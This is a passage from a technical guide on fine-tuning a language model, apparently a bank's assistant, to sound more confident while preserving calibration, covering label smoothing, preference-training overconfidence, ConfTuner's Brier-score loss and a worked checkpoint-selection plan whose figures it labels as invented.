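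The method for spotting known examples could fail too. It identifies them by their low loss, but the loss on "It's Canberra, without question" may be high because the wording is new to the model, even though the fact is not. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem with ordinary free-text answers. Before the model had adapted to the style of the data, the loss separated known from unknown examples with an AUROC of 0.73 on one dataset and 0.71 on another. After a short adaptation period, the figures were 0.89 and 0.91.

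For tone data, a developer can avoid the problem by testing the original model on each question before training. The smoothing should then apply only to the tokens that state the answer, such as "Canberra". Smoothing the tokens that carry the tone, such as "without question", would slow the learning of the tone.

Adding unknown facts to the data can also do harm. Gekhman and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that training on new knowledge can make a model hallucinate. In the FINCH experiment, all the facts about the invented authors were new, yet the Brier score of stated confidence rose sharply. This doesn't contradict the finding by Wang and colleagues, who compared unknown examples with known ones, not with no fine-tuning, and measured answer probabilities, not stated confidence. But it does show that adding new facts is not a general remedy.

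### Preference pairs and a loss that includes calibration error

Preference training can also make a model too confident. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to preference collapse, in which the model favours the preferred reply more strongly than people do. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a model that matched them would give that reply 70% of the pair's combined probability. After collapse, the model might give it 98%. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is right.

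A developer could train a confident tone in this way by pairing each assertive reply with a hedged one and always marking the assertive reply as preferred. With no disagreement in the data, the training would push the model towards a 100% preference for the assertive reply. SFT on rewritten replies is therefore the safer choice for tone, although nobody seems to have compared how the two methods affect calibration.

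Xiao and colleagues repaired the calibration of four preference-trained models with a short second fine-tune. They trained each model to give the correct letter on 3,000 questions from three exam-style datasets, for five epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Each table cell gives the ECE before the repair, after temperature scaling alone, and after the second fine-tune alone.

| Model | New questions from the same sources | ARC-Challenge |
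|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 / 0.113 / 0.024 | 0.121 / 0.068 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.060 / 0.038 | 0.085 / 0.022 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.067 / 0.054 | 0.133 / 0.116 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.080 / 0.065 | 0.132 / 0.099 / 0.042 |

The second fine-tune beat temperature scaling in all four models on questions from the same sources, where it also raised accuracy by one to four points, but in only two of them on ARC-Challenge. The models' general replies seem to have kept their quality, as GPT-4 preferred the repaired model's replies to the original's in 46% to 62% of direct comparisons. A developer who repairs a tone model this way should measure the tone again afterwards, because a judgement of overall quality could miss a partial return to the old wording.

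The researchers also define a threshold, the highest accuracy that a model of a given kind can reach with zero ECE. A model below the threshold, in the "calibratable regime", can in principle become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it, in the "non-calibratable regime", can't avoid some calibration error at its current accuracy. For example, if the threshold is 60%, a model with 70% accuracy can't reach zero ECE without becoming less accurate. These limits follow from the definition, and nobody knows how to calculate the threshold for a real model, so a developer can't use it to plan a fine-tune.

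They treat the four preference-trained models as calibratable because the repair didn't cost accuracy. To test the other regime, they also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, which raised accuracy much further, and added a penalty for calibration error. The penalty works in two alternating steps:

- Sort the training answers into ten bins by confidence and compute the accuracy of each bin.
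- Train the model to move its confidence in each answer towards the accuracy of the answer's bin, while still learning the correct answers.

If the answers in the top bin have an average confidence of 95% but only 80% are right, the penalty pulls the confidence of every answer in that bin towards 80%, whether the answer is right or wrong. By itself, it corrects the scale of the model's confidence much as temperature scaling does, and only the rest of the loss can teach the model which answers are wrong. When the researchers used the penalty alone, the model drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

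With both terms, the Llama model's accuracy on questions from the same sources rose from 62% to 83%, and its ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.090. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose by less than two points. For a tone fine-tune, which shouldn't change accuracy much, the simpler repair is probably the better starting point.

### Training stated confidence directly

If customers see a percentage, or the bank's software reads one, a developer can train that number itself. Li did this with ConfTuner, which applies the Brier score to the tokens that state the confidence. The model answers a question and is about to write a number from 0 to 100. If q_k is its probability of writing the number k, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is:

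loss = Σ_k q_k × (z − k/100)²

Suppose the model would state a confidence of 90% with probability 0.7 and 50% with probability 0.3. If its answer is wrong, the expected squared-error loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. If the answer is right, the loss is 0.08. Training on a wrong answer therefore shifts probability from 90% to 50% and especially to lower confidences.

The loss rewards honest numbers. If answers to some kind of question are right with probability r, the average loss from stating confidence c is:

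r(1 − c)² + (1 − r)c² = (c − r)² + r(1 − r)

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the loss is lowest when c = r. The developer only needs to know whether each answer was right, and doesn't have to supply a target confidence. But a model can also lower this loss by memorising the training questions and stating 0 or 100 for each, so the results on new questions matter most.

Li trained three chat models on about 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require several steps of reasoning, and tested them on that dataset and four others. The table shows ECE before and after training, and AUROC averaged over all five datasets.

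| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, trivia | ECE, common misconceptions | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.377 → 0.196 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.430 → 0.355 | 0.479 → 0.348 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.372 → 0.174 | 0.575 → 0.272 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

Stated confidence improved in all three models, including on kinds of questions absent from training. Discrimination also improved, which rescaling each answer's confidence with one fixed formula can't achieve. But the gains varied a lot. Qwen's ECE was still 0.42 on HotpotQA after training, and it hardly changed on mathematics problems.

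The training took four minutes on four graphics processors. One earlier method took 26 minutes and needed 100,000 sampled replies to build its training data, and another took two hours and needed nine million.

Training on percentages also improved the average calibration of the confidence the model expressed in words. Li asked the trained Llama model to express its uncertainty while answering, and GPT-4o estimated the confidence that its wording implied. Average ECE fell from 0.191 to 0.148, although it rose on one of the five datasets. If the developer has trained the model to sound confident, training on percentages may bring back some of the hedges that the tone training removed. To limit this, the bank can ask for the percentage in a separate request, then check that the model's ordinary replies still sound decisive.

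The bank could also leave the tone model alone and train a second model to rate its answers. Li trained Llama 3.1 8B to state a confidence for GPT-4o's answers. Average ECE fell to 0.097, from 0.164 with GPT-4o's own stated confidence, but AUROC rose only from 0.595 to 0.628. The bank would have to run the second model on every answer, but fine-tuning for tone couldn't change the rater's weights. Assertive wording might still influence the rater's judgement, so the bank should show the rater only the short answer, without phrases such as "without question".

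### A plan for one confident-tone fine-tune

Suppose the bank has 2,600 past conversations and wants its assistant to sound more confident. The figures in this plan are invented unless they come from a named source. Nobody seems to have tested the whole combination.

The bank first asks the original model each customer's question ten times and checks the answers. The model gets 1,900 questions right at least nine times and the other 700 less often. The bank rewrites the replies to those 1,900 questions to sound assertive. For the other 700, it corrects any factual errors but keeps the hedges, so the data include examples where caution is appropriate. Shi and colleagues' adaptive tone also varied the style of the replies, but by subject.

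The bank then adds 600 exam questions with their correct answer letters. The original model gets half of these questions wrong. The questions let the loss penalise confident mistakes. They make up less than a fifth of the 3,200 examples, which limits the risk from teaching new facts. The neutral control trains on the same exam questions and the same 2,600 conversations, but without the assertive wording in the conversations.

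Both models use LoRA with a rank of 8 and a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵, the settings Wang and colleagues used. With 16 examples per batch, two epochs take 400 steps. The bank saves checkpoints at 40, 100, 200 and 400 steps and tests each on 4,000 questions outside the training data, 500 of them from its own customers. It measures the kind of confidence its review queue uses. Coverage in the table is the largest share of questions that the model can answer with an error rate of at most 10%.

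| Step | Decisive replies to questions the model knows | ECE above the control's | Coverage, tone model | Coverage, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52% | 0.000 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 74% | 0.006 | 39% | 40% |
| 200 | 86% | 0.018 | 37% | 40% |
| 400 | 93% | 0.055 | 24% | 39% |

The bank writes its stopping rule before training. It will take the earliest checkpoint that meets all these conditions:

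- At least 80% of the replies to questions that the model knows are decisive.
- The upper end of the paired 95% interval for the extra ECE is below 0.03.
- Coverage is no more than five points below the control's.

The checkpoint at step 200 passes. With 4,000 questions, the interval might extend about 0.009 either side of the estimate, so its upper end would be 0.027. Training to step 400 would make another 7% of the replies decisive, but coverage would be 15 points below the control's, so staff would have to check 150 more answers for every 1,000 customer questions.

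If no checkpoint passes, the measurements suggest what to change:

- If accuracy has fallen, halve the learning rate.
- If accuracy is steady but answer probabilities have risen, add label smoothing to the answer tokens of the known examples.
- If only stated confidence has risen, add ConfTuner's loss on about 2,000 questions with checked answers.

The bank should make one change at a time and apply it to the control as well.

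A pilot with one random seed takes two training runs and eight checkpoints. Once a checkpoint passes, the bank repeats both runs with five new seeds, stopping at step 200, and tests the ten models on 4,000 questions not used to choose the checkpoint. It fits a temperature and sets the threshold for its review queue only after this test.
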